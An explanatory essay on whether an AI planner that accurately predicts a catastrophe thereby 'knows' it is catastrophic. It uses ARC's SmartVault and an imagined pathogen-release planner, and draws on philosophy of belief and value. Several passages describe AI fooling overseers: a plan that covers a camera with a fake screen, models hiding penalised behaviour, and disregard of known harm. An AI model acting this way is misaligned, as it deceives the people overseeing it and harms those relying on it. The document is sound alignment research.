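# Knowing the Physical Facts of an Outcome and Knowing That It Is Catastrophic by Human Lights

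## The question and two examples

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose what to do by predicting the outcome of each possible action. Such a system can correctly predict every physical detail of an outcome that people would call a catastrophe, while nothing inside the system marks it as one. The system may have no concept of catastrophe, or it may have learned one, for instance from human writing, but never apply it to the prediction. Does the system know that the outcome is catastrophic? The answer depends partly on what "knows" means and partly on how AI systems work inside.

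Here, an outcome is catastrophic by human lights if people would judge it catastrophic, given that they understood what had happened and nobody had manipulated them. The condition about manipulation is included because an AI system could cause a disaster and leave people believing that all is well.

This report uses two imagined systems as examples throughout. People cannot see the bad outcome in one, while in the other it appears in the forecast in plain figures.

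### The SmartVault

The first example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. It has a vast number of sensors and actuators (moving parts that can stop a robbery). The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators well enough to defeat a clever burglar, so an AI system operates them.

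The central part of this system is a predictor, which works out what will happen, or what sensors will show, if the system takes an action. The SmartVault's predictor takes in the camera's observations so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the developers train another model to predict those judgments. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage this model rates well.

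People can follow some simple action sequences, but they can judge many others only by the predicted footage. Suppose a skilled burglar is on the way. Locking the door would not stop him, and the predicted footage for that plan shows an empty pedestal. A long and delicate sequence of actuator movements would probably stop him. Another long sequence lets him take the diamond but covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. The footage from this last plan looks perfect every time, so the plan gets the best rating and the search picks it.

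Christiano and colleagues consider the obvious remedy of installing more cameras and having people watch more closely. They think it sensible but will not rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan might get past any set of sensors, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is already in a bad position. They also don't expect everyone to decline to build systems of this kind, since the method may work very well.

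The predictor first computes an internal description of what is going on, called the latent state, and then extracts the footage from it. If *o* stands for the observations so far and *a* for a sequence of actions, the latent state is *z* = *f*(*o*, *a*) and the footage is *v* = *g*(*z*). The search looks for the *a* with the highest rating *R*(*v*). The rating depends only on the footage, so whatever *z* contains about the burglar affects the choice only as far as it shows up on camera.

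To make the latent state concrete, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor is a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. Some variables might be high-level (whether the diamond is in the room) and others very low-level (the voltage on a particular wire). The predictor fixes the variables for the early footage and the actions, computes the probabilities of all the others, and reads off the later footage. Christiano and colleagues admit that a real model would be much messier. But if the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond *because* the burglar will tamper with the camera, those probabilities must reflect the tampering somewhere. They therefore say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, with the word in quotation marks, since it could not otherwise have predicted what the camera would show once it stopped showing the room.

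They want a way to extract this information. A later note, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, restates the aim as distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will "actually" stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay. An added component might answer questions about the diamond from the latent state, but it could learn to report either what the latent state implies (a direct translator) or what a person watching the footage would believe (a human simulator).

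The latent state may also not be in human terms. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to describe the world. The owner's ontology contains diamonds, burglars and cameras, but the predictor might predict the footage very accurately using positions of atoms, or quantities that no person has ever named. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

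Losing a diamond is not a catastrophe, but Christiano and colleagues call the scenario a simplified caricature, and the diamond stands for anything people need to keep safe. They also describe a full-scale version, in which AI systems are building a complicated factory in Tanzania and people understand too little of what happens there to tell whether it is making tiny drones that will try to kill everyone. When the SmartVault is used below as an example of catastrophe, assume this larger scale, with human lives in place of the diamond.

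### The pathogen release

The second example is a planning system in charge of a large project. It compares possible plans, and for one of them it predicts the following events. A container opens and a pathogen escapes. People nearby fall ill, the infection spreads to other cities, and within a year two million people have died. The prediction is correct at every step. The system scores plans by how soon they finish the project, and this plan finishes soonest.

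In this example, nobody has tampered with a camera. The output includes the deaths, and anyone who read it would reject the plan at once. The system has the physical facts, but it may lack an evaluative concept, which is a concept of how good or bad something is, such as harm, wrong or catastrophe. A human who reads the description "Two million people have died" judges it a catastrophe so quickly that the judgment hardly feels like a separate step. A planning system needs something that makes this judgment, and it may not have it.

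The SmartVault example requires the same step after the facts about the burglar are known. Christiano and colleagues stress that these facts are ordinary, because people understand perfectly well what it means for a camera not to show what is really in the room. Their claim about what the predictor "knows" concerns facts of this kind. They treat the question of how good an action's consequences are as far outside what they are trying to extract.

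An AI and its overseers can also have different ontologies of disease. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI whose model of influenza includes viruses, while its overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes the illness. The AI and its overseers agree on who is sick but disagree about what makes them sick. The forecast of the pathogen release might be even further from ordinary speech, containing only rates and counts, with a quantity that falls by two million and nothing that corresponds to a person or a death.

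### Why it matters what "knows" covers

One proposed safety standard for AI is that a model must never take an action that it knows to be catastrophic. The standard excludes accidents that the model could not have foreseen and requires only that the model act on what it has already worked out, so it is far more modest than a requirement that the model never cause a catastrophe. Whether a model meets the standard depends on what "knows" means. If a model knows that an outcome is catastrophic whenever it has predicted the facts that make it so, the planning system violates the standard when it releases the pathogen. If knowing also requires a concept of catastrophe, a system without that concept can release the pathogen without violating the standard.

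Existing definitions do not settle the question. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) includes a knowledge condition for directly intending a result, which is that the agent should be able to observe or infer that result. The planning system infers two million deaths, so it meets this condition, which doesn't require any evaluative concept. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) repeats Shanahan's warning against describing AI systems with terms such as "believes", "knows" and "intends", which borrow from our understanding of human minds.

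A rule about intention would avoid the problem, but it would miss the pathogen case. Informally, *The Reasons that Agents Act* defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that some other action would also cause it would make that other action just as good for the agent. The planning system scores plans only on speed, so guaranteeing that a slower plan would also kill two million people would not make that plan any more attractive to it. The deaths are therefore a side effect that the system predicted but did not intend. To cover such side effects, a rule has to refer to what the agent foresaw or knew, or not refer to the agent's mind at all.

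Some of ARC's current work takes the last of these routes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, describes a plan to estimate from a model's structure how likely it is to fail catastrophically, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Failure here includes coups and the sabotage of a newer model's training. The plan doesn't depend on what the model knows, but it still needs some notion of which behaviour is good, which the piece describes as the most neglected part of the agenda. The SmartVault was built around the distinction between making the world good and making the user think that it is good, which the piece says remains "a real technical problem, not a philosophical aside".

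### Four cases

A model that has correctly predicted a catastrophic outcome can relate in one of four ways to the fact that the outcome is catastrophic. Each way has a short name, used below.

1. No concept: the model predicts the outcome and has no evaluative concept under which to bring it.
2. Unconnected: the model has the concept and does not connect it to the prediction.
3. Disregard: the model connects them, judges the outcome catastrophic, and acts anyway.
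4. Restraint: the model connects them and for that reason does not act.

In the SmartVault notation, the question is whether the system contains an evaluation *E*, whether it ever applies *E* to the latent state *z*, and whether the result affects the choice of *a*.

The SmartVault with no concept has a latent state that tracks the burglar, the screen and the diamond as it leaves the building, in whatever terms proved useful for predicting footage. It distinguishes a theft from a delivery only by the different footage they lead to. The planning system with no concept has an accurate figure for deaths, as it might for rainfall. It uses that figure to calculate others, such as how many workers will be available in the spring, but does not count the deaths against the plan.

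The SmartVault as ARC describes it may be closer to the unconnected case, because it includes a model that predicts human ratings. That model has learned something about what people like and dislike. Whether this amounts to an evaluative concept is open to dispute. If it does, the concept is applied only to the footage, because the rating model never receives the latent state. The model therefore gives full marks to footage that still shows the diamond after it has gone. In the pathogen example, the unconnected case could be a planning system with a language model attached. The language model answers yes when asked in English whether an epidemic that kills two million people would be a catastrophe. But the forecast is stored in another part of the system as a table of rates and counts, and no process asks the language model whether the outcome in that table would be a catastrophe.

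With disregard, the system makes the connection, but this doesn't affect which plan it chooses. The SmartVault's latent state includes the theft, and the system classifies the theft as a disaster for the owner, but the search still picks the plan with the screen because it ranks plans by footage. The planning system likewise labels the release a catastrophe and goes ahead, because the label doesn't affect how it scores plans. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes this possibility with a stock phrase, "the genie knows but doesn't care", and points out that a system can understand what "harmlessness" means without being motivated by it. Training might even push models in this direction. Paul Christiano, one of the originators of the SmartVault, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that when developers penalise bad behaviour, they could end up with models that still seek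 reward and simply try harder to avoid the penalty. Such a model could understand very well what people count as bad and use that understanding to work out what to conceal.

In the restraint case, the SmartVault finds the plan with the screen, recognizes that the diamond would be gone and that the owner would consider this a disaster, and rejects the plan even though its footage would have been rated best. The planning system decides against releasing the pathogen and accepts a later finish. In both examples, the system must reject the plan because it judges that humans would consider the outcome catastrophic. A planning system that rejects the same plan because the container is expensive to open also releases no pathogen, but it could belong to the no-concept case, and it might choose differently if the price fell.

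## Different meanings of "knows that the outcome is catastrophic"

Suppose a journalist writes that a planning system knew a catastrophe was coming when it released a pathogen. The sentence could mean that a certain event was in fact a catastrophe and that the system knew this event would happen. It could also mean that the system knew that something catastrophic would happen. Philosophers call the first claim *de re* ("about the thing") and the second *de dicto* ("about what is said"). Only the *de re* claim can be true of a system that has no concept of catastrophe.

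Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, explains the difference with Ernest, a sportsman in Africa who is hunting lions. Usually this means that any lion will do, but it might mean that Ernest is after one particular animal, such as a stray from a circus. If ∃*x* stands for "there is an *x* such that", the two meanings are:

- Any lion: Ernest strives that ∃*x* (*x* is a lion and Ernest finds *x*).
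- A particular lion: ∃*x* (*x* is a lion and Ernest strives that Ernest finds *x*).

In the formula for a particular lion, the word "lion" is outside the description of what Ernest is striving for. The speaker supplies it, and Ernest might think he is tracking a leopard. The speaker also supplies the word "catastrophe" in the formula for the planning system with no concept of catastrophe: ∃*x* (*x* is a catastrophe and the system knows that *x* will happen).

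Conversely, someone can expect a catastrophe without having any particular event in mind, for example if they are sure that a terrible pandemic will strike within the next century. A safety rule deals with one predicted outcome at a time, so we should ask whether the model knows that the particular outcome is a catastrophe.

The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that a person can know something about a thing under one description and not under another. Someone may know that the evening star is a planet and not know that the morning star is, although both are Venus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* describes how swapping one name for another name of the same thing after a verb like "believes" can make a true sentence false.

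In Quine's best-known case, a man called Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and thinks he is a spy. Ralph has also once seen a grey-haired man at the beach, and regards him as a pillar of the community. Both are the same man, Bernard Ortcutt. Quine separates two belief relations. The first is between Ralph and a whole proposition, and it depends on how Ortcutt is described: Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy, and does not believe that the man at the beach is. The second is between Ralph, Ortcutt himself and the property of being a spy, however Ortcutt is described. In this sense Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy and also believes him not to be one, though Quine adds that this does not make Ralph's beliefs contradictory.

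An AI system could be like Ralph. Suppose the language model attached to the planning system has read a safety manual that describes the pathogen's escape as a catastrophe. The forecast lists the same escape as the result of "plan 5". The system answers that the accident in the manual would be a catastrophe, but when someone asks about plan 5, it answers that the plan finishes early.

### Three readings

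The sentence "the model knows that the outcome is catastrophic" therefore needs a definition. This report uses three:

- On the factual reading, a model knows that an outcome is catastrophic if it knows the facts that make it so.
- On the conceptual reading, it knows this only if it represents the outcome as catastrophic.
- On the dispositional reading, it knows this if it would say so when asked clearly and answering honestly.

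They give different results for the four cases described earlier, assuming that the system can answer questions at all.

| Case | Factual | Conceptual | Dispositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept | Knows | Does not know | Does not know |
| Unconnected | Knows | Does not know | Depends on the question |
| Disregard | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Restraint | Knows | Knows | Knows |

Philosophers who write about blame face much the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* uses the example of John, who does something to a treadmill and makes Mary fall. One proposed condition for blaming John is that he was aware of the moral significance of what he did. This could mean that he believed the act was wrong, or only that he believed it had the features that make it wrong. An adult human who has one of these beliefs usually has the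 other, but the planning system may have a detailed account of the features without the belief that the act is wrong.

Quine did not think it was a mistake in itself to describe such a system with a word for which it has no equivalent. He was willing to describe a mouse's fear of a cat with an English sentence, and said this was "a little like describing a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise". The current did flow clockwise, although there were no clocks. But the comparison only justifies using the word, not concluding that the mouse, or the planning system, has anything inside it that corresponds to the word.

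### Six possible outcomes

The choice between the factual and conceptual readings depends partly on what a belief's content is. A small example makes this clear. Suppose that the project can end in only six ways:

- *s*1: It finishes in ten months and nobody is hurt.
- *s*2: It finishes in fourteen months and nobody is hurt.
- *s*3: It finishes in fourteen months and nobody is hurt, but a false news report convinces the public that it killed thousands.
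- *s*4: It finishes in nine months. It also contaminates drinking water, which shortens millions of lives, and falsified tests hide this from everyone.
- *s*5: It finishes in eight months, and the pathogen kills two million people.
- *s*6: It never finishes, because a deadlier pathogen kills everyone.

The catastrophic outcomes form the set *C* = {*s*4, *s*5, *s*6}. The planning system is certain that plan 5 will lead to *s*5.

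On a theory associated with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. Let *K* be the set of worlds that a model's knowledge leaves open. The model knows a proposition *P* if every world in *K* is also in *P*, that is, if *K* ⊆ *P*. The planning system has *K* = {*s*5}, and {*s*5} ⊆ *C*, so it already knows that the outcome is catastrophic. So does a model that cannot decide between *s*5 and *s*6. A model that cannot decide between *s*3 and *s*5 does not know this, but it can have some degree of confidence in it. For example, a model that gives *s*3 a probability of 0.1, *s*5 a probability of 0.7 and *s*6 a probability of 0.2 has a confidence of 0.9 that the outcome is catastrophic.

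This is knowledge in a very thin sense. Six outcomes form 2⁶ = 64 sets, and a model that is certain of *s*5 knows the 32 propositions whose sets include it. One of these sets is *C*, and another is {*s*2, *s*5}, which has no practical use. The model knows that the outcome is catastrophic in the same way that it knows the outcome is *s*2 or *s*5, and it doesn't need any idea of what the members of either set have in common.

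Someone who favours the theory could answer that the model isn't missing any information about what will happen. If a programmer gives it a score for each outcome, with very low scores for *s*4, *s*5 and *s*6, it will reject plan 5 without learning anything new about the pathogen. This is true, but the programmer had to decide which outcomes should get the low scores, so the model didn't have to classify them itself.

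*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes one standard view on which propositions are made up of concepts. For example, the proposition that the Golden Gate Bridge is large includes a concept of the bridge. If so, the proposition that *s*5 is catastrophic includes a concept of catastrophe, and a model can be certain of *s*5 without knowing that *s*5 is catastrophic. To know this, the model also needs something like a function *c* that gives 1 for catastrophic outcomes and 0 for the rest, and it has to apply *c* to *s*5. This step is trivial with six labelled outcomes but may take a great deal of computation when the forecast consists of the positions of atoms.

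Having the concept active somewhere in the system is not enough either. Chalmers points out that a system whose concepts of killing and of humans are both active might be representing that people are to be killed, or that they are not to be. The system might also believe a proposition, have it as a goal, or only suppose it for the sake of argument. So on the conceptual reading, the planning system must have a belief that applies the concept of catastrophe to the outcome of plan 5. Because the system is still comparing plans, the belief will have the form "if plan 5 goes ahead, the result will be a catastrophe".

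Chalmers leaves room for contents that don't resemble sentences. A mouse has a map-like representation of places, and he allows that sets of possible worlds might describe what such a map represents. The SmartVault's latent state may well be more like the mouse's map than a sentence. If so, sets of worlds are a convenient way to describe what the system predicts, but concepts can still be used to describe how it evaluates the prediction.

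### The problem of knowing too much

The sets-of-worlds theory has a well-known problem called logical omniscience. If *K* ⊆ *P*, and *P* entails *Q*, then *K* ⊆ *Q*, so anyone who knows something also knows everything that follows from it. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so everyone knows all of mathematics. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, gives everyday examples that seem to count against this. People say they don't know the 12th digit of pi, complain about their change because they have miscounted it, and make stupid moves at chess. On the simple version of the theory, anyone who knew the rules of chess and the position would know the best move.

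Stalnaker has two replies. One is that ignorance of mathematics is ignorance about language, in that the person does not know that a certain sentence expresses a truth. The other is that a person's beliefs can be fragmented into separate bodies, which the person does not always combine.

Fragmentation doesn't help here, though it looks like a good description of the unconnected case, in which the forecast and the language model are in different parts of the system. It explains why someone might fail to put two pieces of knowledge together, but on the sets-of-worlds theory there is only one piece. Since {*s*5} is inside *C*, the part that contains the forecast already knows that the outcome is catastrophic, without the language model.

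The reply about language does better, because the forecasting part may not know that people use the word "catastrophic" for a set that includes *s*5. But anyone who gives this reply admits that the system is missing something about catastrophe very close to what the conceptual reading requires. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, defends the reply about language but thinks it still credits people with too much mathematical knowledge if they are assumed to know everything their knowledge entails. She therefore adds a computational model of knowledge. If knowing something depends on being able to compute it, then it matters whether the planning system can carry out the classifying step, and the factual reading ignores this.

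### The problem of perfect information

The conceptual reading has a different problem. Imagine a system that can predict the movement of every particle on Earth and is about to cause *s*6. If it has never grouped outcomes the way people do, on this reading it does not know that *s*6 is catastrophic. It seems perverse to say that a system with perfect information lacks knowledge that any child would have.

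Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, follows a suggestion by Robert Nozick and discusses such beings as Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They see only particles, not brokers or sell orders, yet they can predict days in advance which ink marks will record the closing share prices. Dennett thinks they would still miss something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords. They may not see that many other movements, even by other people, would have counted as the same order and had the same effect on the market.

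Similarly, a perfect predictor could be right about every death in *s*5 and not know that people would group it with a flood that had the same death toll. A system that can't group outcomes this way can follow an instruction to avoid catastrophes only for those that somebody has listed for it. So the conceptual reading identifies a real difference between two systems with equally good forecasts.

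Dennett also thinks that his Martians must regard themselves as having beliefs and desires, because they observe, theorise and communicate. They would therefore have these concepts even if they failed to apply them to humans. I doubt that similar reasoning removes the problem for AI, even if it shows that any sufficiently intelligent system has some concept of things going badly.

Dennett's reason applies to beings that communicate and form theories, and a component that only calculates what happens next may do neither. Also, a concept of what is bad for Martians would not be a concept of what is bad by human lights.

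The objection also has a more everyday form. If a person said, "I knew that two million people would die, but I didn't know it would be a catastrophe", nobody would believe it. Dennett gives a similar example, in which someone who watched a gun being loaded claims not to have known that it was loaded. He explains such reactions with the rule that we should attribute to a system, as beliefs, the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. For example, he does not normally know the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers in a room, because he doesn't care about it. The planning system's only interest is in finishing soon. The number of deaths is relevant to that, because it affects how many workers will be available, but the fact that people would call the deaths a catastrophe is not. Dennett's rule therefore explains why the human excuse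 is unbelievable without implying that the planning system has judged the deaths to be a catastrophe.

People who accept the conceptual reading can say that the system lacks only the knowledge that the outcome is catastrophic. It still knows that everyone will die. Whether a rule should treat that knowledge as enough is a separate question from what the system represents.

Dennett's discussion of thermostats helps explain what it takes to have a concept. A simple thermostat has no concept of heat, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines giving it more connections to the world. It gets an eye that can see people shivering, it learns that Winnipeg is cold in December, and it chooses and buys its own fuel. As the connections multiply, fewer and fewer interpretations of its internal states remain plausible, until in practice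 only one is left. If the planning system uses its figure for deaths only to calculate how many workers will be left, it is more like the simple thermostat, since a figure for people moving abroad would do the same job. On this account, having a concept is a matter of degree, and some systems will be borderline cases.

### What the model would say if asked

The dispositional reading does not require settling what the content of a belief is, and it fits much of how people talk about knowledge. Chalmers notes that he believes Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. He calls such beliefs dispositional and contrasts them with occurrent beliefs, which are active at the time. He suggests that a neural network's weights would encode its dispositional beliefs and its activations would encode its occurrent ones. A language model's weights may therefore encode the belief that mass death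 is catastrophic while its activations encode no judgment about plan 5.

The result depends heavily on the question. Someone who asks, "Would an epidemic that kills two million people be a catastrophe?" has already translated the forecast into human terms, so a correct answer shows only that the system has the concept. The same system might fail when asked, "Would the outcome of plan 5 be a catastrophe?", because it then has to find the forecast, interpret it and classify it.

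Even a correct answer to the second question may come from work the system did only because someone asked. A person who has never thought about 17 + 26 will say 43 almost at once, and most people would agree that she already knew the answer. If a question takes her a week of calculation, it is more natural to say that she found out the answer. The dispositional reading therefore needs a limit on the work between the question and the answer. Without one, a capable enough model would count as knowing almost anything it could work out, and the reading would have the same problem with omniscience as the sets-of-worlds theory.

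### Facts about how people would judge

Nothing so far explains why *s*4, *s*5 and *s*6 belong in *C*. One answer is that catastrophe depends on human responses, as the phrase "by human lights" suggests. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) gives a general theory of this kind, in which something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis says this leaves five questions: what valuing is, which things it applies to, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily.

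The earlier definition of "catastrophic by human lights" settles some of these questions. The attitude is judging something a catastrophe, the things judged are outcomes, and the ideal conditions are understanding and freedom from manipulation.

The conditions are essential because people's actual verdicts would give the wrong set of catastrophic outcomes. In *s*3, nobody has been hurt, but the public believes that thousands have died and condemns the project. In *s*4, people are dying early, but the falsified tests have convinced them that the water is safe. *s*5 is the only catastrophe that people judge correctly, and only the survivors can judge it, since two million people are dead. In *s*6, everyone is dead, so nobody gives a verdict. Actual verdicts would therefore make the set of catastrophic outcomes {*s*3, *s*5}, and a system trained to avoid bad verdicts could do well by choosing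 *s*4 or *s*6.

It is better to ask what people would say about each outcome if they had a full and accurate description of it. They do not need to be alive in the outcome to judge it. Using the judgments of people as they are now, rather than as the outcome leaves them, prevents an AI system from making a catastrophe count as a success by first changing people so that they welcome it. Lewis has a related worry about his own theory. It does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he says that it "comes too close for comfort".

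On this account, whether an outcome is catastrophic by human lights is partly a fact about psychology. A model that can predict people's reactions could therefore predict it, much as it predicts the spread of a disease. This makes the factual reading more demanding than it first appeared, because a system could know every physical detail of the release and not know how people would judge it. Someone who accepts the factual reading has to decide whether the system only needs to know about the deaths, which are what people would be reacting to, or must also know how people would react.

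People may react differently to the same outcome. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this lack of convergence a recurring problem for dispositional theories. The problem matters little for *s*5 and *s*6. But informed people might continue to disagree about an outcome in which a long war ends but a whole culture disappears. A model could then predict every individual verdict correctly even though there would be no single human verdict for it to know.

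Predicting a verdict is also different from sharing it. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), the symposium in which Lewis's paper first appeared, Michael Smith distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it. A person may know that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a letter written in the third person, and have no wish to write one. Smith argues that judging something desirable is more closely connected to motivation, because someone who makes that judgment either has some motivation to act accordingly or is irrational. If he is right, a model that predicts human verdicts but is completely indifferent to them may not be making an evaluative judgment of its own. It could still know what humans would judge, which is all that "by human lights" requires, so the disregard case is possible.

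### Whether the physical facts settle the matter

The philosopher Frank Jackson argues that evaluative facts follow from descriptive ones. If his argument works, a system with a complete description of an outcome has everything it needs to determine whether the outcome is catastrophic. The argument starts from a premise that most philosophers accept, called supervenience: if two possible worlds are exactly alike descriptively, they are exactly alike ethically. Course notes by Brandom quote the main steps as follows.

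1. Take any ethical sentence *E*. For each world in which *E* is true, there is a complete descriptive sentence about that world. Call these sentences *D*1, *D*2 and so on.
2. Let *D* be the sentence "*D*1 or *D*2 or ...", which is also purely descriptive.
3. *E* entails *D*, because every world in which *E* is true is one of the worlds that *D* covers.
4. *D* entails *E*, because otherwise two worlds could be alike descriptively and differ ethically.
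5. *E* and *D* are therefore true in exactly the same worlds.

Jackson applies the same reasoning to ethical predicates and concludes that ethical properties are descriptive properties. In the six-outcome example, "a catastrophe happens" would be equivalent to "*s*4 or *s*5 or *s*6 happens".

Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that Jackson's conclusion about properties needs a stronger premise than the one he states, and that the stronger premises are more doubtful. Philosophers who think moral properties are not natural also resist the conclusion. Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, illustrates their view with a story in which God creates all the natural things in a world, but the world has no moral properties until God adds them, along with laws connecting them to the natural properties. If these philosophers are right, a model with a complete natural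 description would be missing some facts.

Even if Jackson is right, his argument supports the factual reading less than it might seem to. Whoever writes out *D* must already know which worlds *E* is true in. A model could have the complete description *D*5 and be unable to tell that it is on the list.

The traditional reply to views like Jackson's is the open-question argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* discusses. A competent speaker can accept any natural description of an act or outcome and still sensibly ask whether the act or outcome is good or bad. So, the argument goes, being good or bad can't be the same as fitting the description. Naturalists usually answer that the question is open only because the two concepts are different, and that different concepts can pick out one property. People could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though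 it is. Even on this answer, a model can have the descriptive concept and apply it correctly without making the evaluative judgment.

The phrase "by human lights" avoids part of this dispute. The claim that informed people would judge *s*5 a catastrophe is a descriptive claim about people, so it follows from a complete enough description of the world and its people, whether or not Jackson is right about ethics. Whether their judgment would be correct is a separate question, and knowing how they would judge doesn't require answering it.

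## Translating a physical description into human concepts

A system with a complete description of the world must still work out whether people would judge an outcome a catastrophe. It needs a map from states in its own terms to the corresponding states in human terms. The map can be short for a question about a diamond. It is much less clear what a map for "catastrophe" would have to compute, and some philosophers doubt that a purely physical description would reveal anything catastrophes have in common.

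### Matching two Bayes nets

Christiano and colleagues study this map in a simplified setting where the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net for inference. Each node in the net is a variable with a table of probabilities for its possible values, which depend only on the values of the nodes with arrows pointing to it. To find the probability that all the variables take a particular set of values, we multiply the matching entries, one from each table.

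Suppose the SmartVault owner's net has three nodes: *D* (the diamond is in the vault), *T* (someone has tampered with the camera) and *F* (the footage shows the diamond). Arrows run from *D* and *T* to *F*. The owner gives *D* a probability of 0.9 and *T* a probability of 0.01, and treats them as independent. The footage shows the diamond if it is there or if someone has tampered with the camera, and otherwise it shows an empty pedestal. Then:

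- P(*F*) = 1 − (0.1 × 0.99) = 0.901
- P(*D* given *F*) = 0.9 / 0.901 ≈ 0.999

An owner who sees the diamond on the screen is 99.9% confident that it is in the vault. This confidence assumes that camera tampering and theft are independent, but a burglar tampers with the camera in order to take the diamond.

The predictor's net is much larger than the human's, and the predictor has already inferred what the burglar will do. Christiano and colleagues expect each node in the human's net to correspond to a function of nodes in the predictor's net. A direct translator applies these functions to the predictor's inferences, so it doesn't have to reason from the footage as the owner does.

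In the SmartVault example, the human has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor instead has one node for each position (*x*, *y*, *z*), whose value is whatever is at that position. The translator searches the positions until it finds the diamond, then sets the human's node to the option that covers that position. If the predictor is uncertain, then for each option the translator can add up the probabilities of all the states that lead to it.

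Translating "inside the SmartVault" is close to a pure lookup, because the building stays where it is and a list of coordinates is enough. "Inside a robber's pack" takes more work, because the pack moves and the translator has to find it from the contents of other positions. The translator also has to distinguish a robber from a courier, who might look the same, carry the same pack, and differ only in whether the owner agreed to the trip last week. The relevant physical facts are then in the owner's memory or in a signed contract, far from the diamond.

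### From positions to deaths to a catastrophe

Suppose that the planning system's predictor stores what is at every position at every moment, and the human node is "people are dying". The translator has to find the arrangements of matter that are people, follow each person through time even as the atoms in their body change, and decide when each one has died. A list of coordinates can't do this, but doctors agree in nearly all cases about whether someone has died, so developers could label many examples and compare the translator's count with death certificates.

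The outcome *s*4, in which contaminated water shortens millions of lives, adds another difficulty because the people in that forecast may not die in unusual ways. To find that their lives are shorter, the translator must compare the forecast with one for a plan that leaves the water clean. The value of the human node is then a function of two runs of the predictor, so examining a single latent state more closely would not reveal it.

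A rule for identifying a catastrophe from a physical description might start with a threshold number of deaths. It should count only deaths that would not have happened anyway, since tens of millions of people die every year and nobody calls an ordinary year a catastrophe. It should also cover outcomes in which everyone survives but goes permanently blind, or lives under a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow, so it needs some way of comparing these losses with deaths.

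Each of these corrections comes from someone who already has the concept and notices that the rule gives the wrong answer, not from anything in the list of positions. The function for catastrophes is not a lookup, because people find out what the rule should be partly by judging cases, whereas the vault's owner can state in advance which coordinates count as inside.

The translator could avoid needing a rule by giving an accurate description of the outcome to a model of informed, unmanipulated people and reporting their verdict. However, the description must be in terms that people understand, so the translator must already have expressed the physical facts in concepts such as deaths and shortened lives. It also needs a working model of how people evaluate things, which is much more than a dictionary. If the model of people receives only the camera footage instead of an accurate description,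 the result is a human simulator.

### How the two ontologies can differ

The (*x*, *y*, *z*) example is an easy case of ontology mismatch, where a model's ontology has no ready counterparts for human concepts. Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch.

In the most familiar kind of mismatch between human and AI concepts, the AI describes the world at a lower level. People might think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI thinks in terms of atoms, or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find this a useful mental picture but don't think it very likely.

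The AI might instead use higher-level concepts that people lack. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that makes long-term predictions using alien principles about memes and sociology, with no reference to what any individual believes or wants. Such an AI could forecast how the pathogen release would affect a whole society without representing any particular death. They think translation would still be possible, since the AI should be good at predicting what individual people say. But if the AI's quantities are consistent with different death tolls, no function of them can give the exact number, and the translator can offer only probabilities.

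They worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's internal structure is neither higher-level nor lower-level than human concepts and people might not recognise it as made of abstractions. Their example is large language models, in which researchers can recognise some computations but not others. In 2021, they thought that these models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had yet located, and that some of the models' thinking might be alien and have no short explanation. Researchers have since gathered evidence on which concepts models form, but the theoretical problem does not depend on how common each kind of mismatch is.

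The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that most human concepts translate faithfully, and without enormous length, into a capable AI's ontology. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) puts a probability of roughly 10–20% on the opposite view, which he attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the extreme version of that view, a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the AI. An instruction to avoid catastrophes would then have no exact meaning, even for a fully cooperative AI.

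### Why a better predictor can be harder to translate

Christiano and colleagues argue that translation can get harder as predictors improve, even though a better predictor has more of the facts. Suppose a translator only has to report how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translator has to pick out the ones shaped like people. If the predictor represents molecules, the translator must first work out which molecules form a body. Representing atoms or fields adds further layers, and each layer makes the function from the predictor's nodes to the number of people longer.

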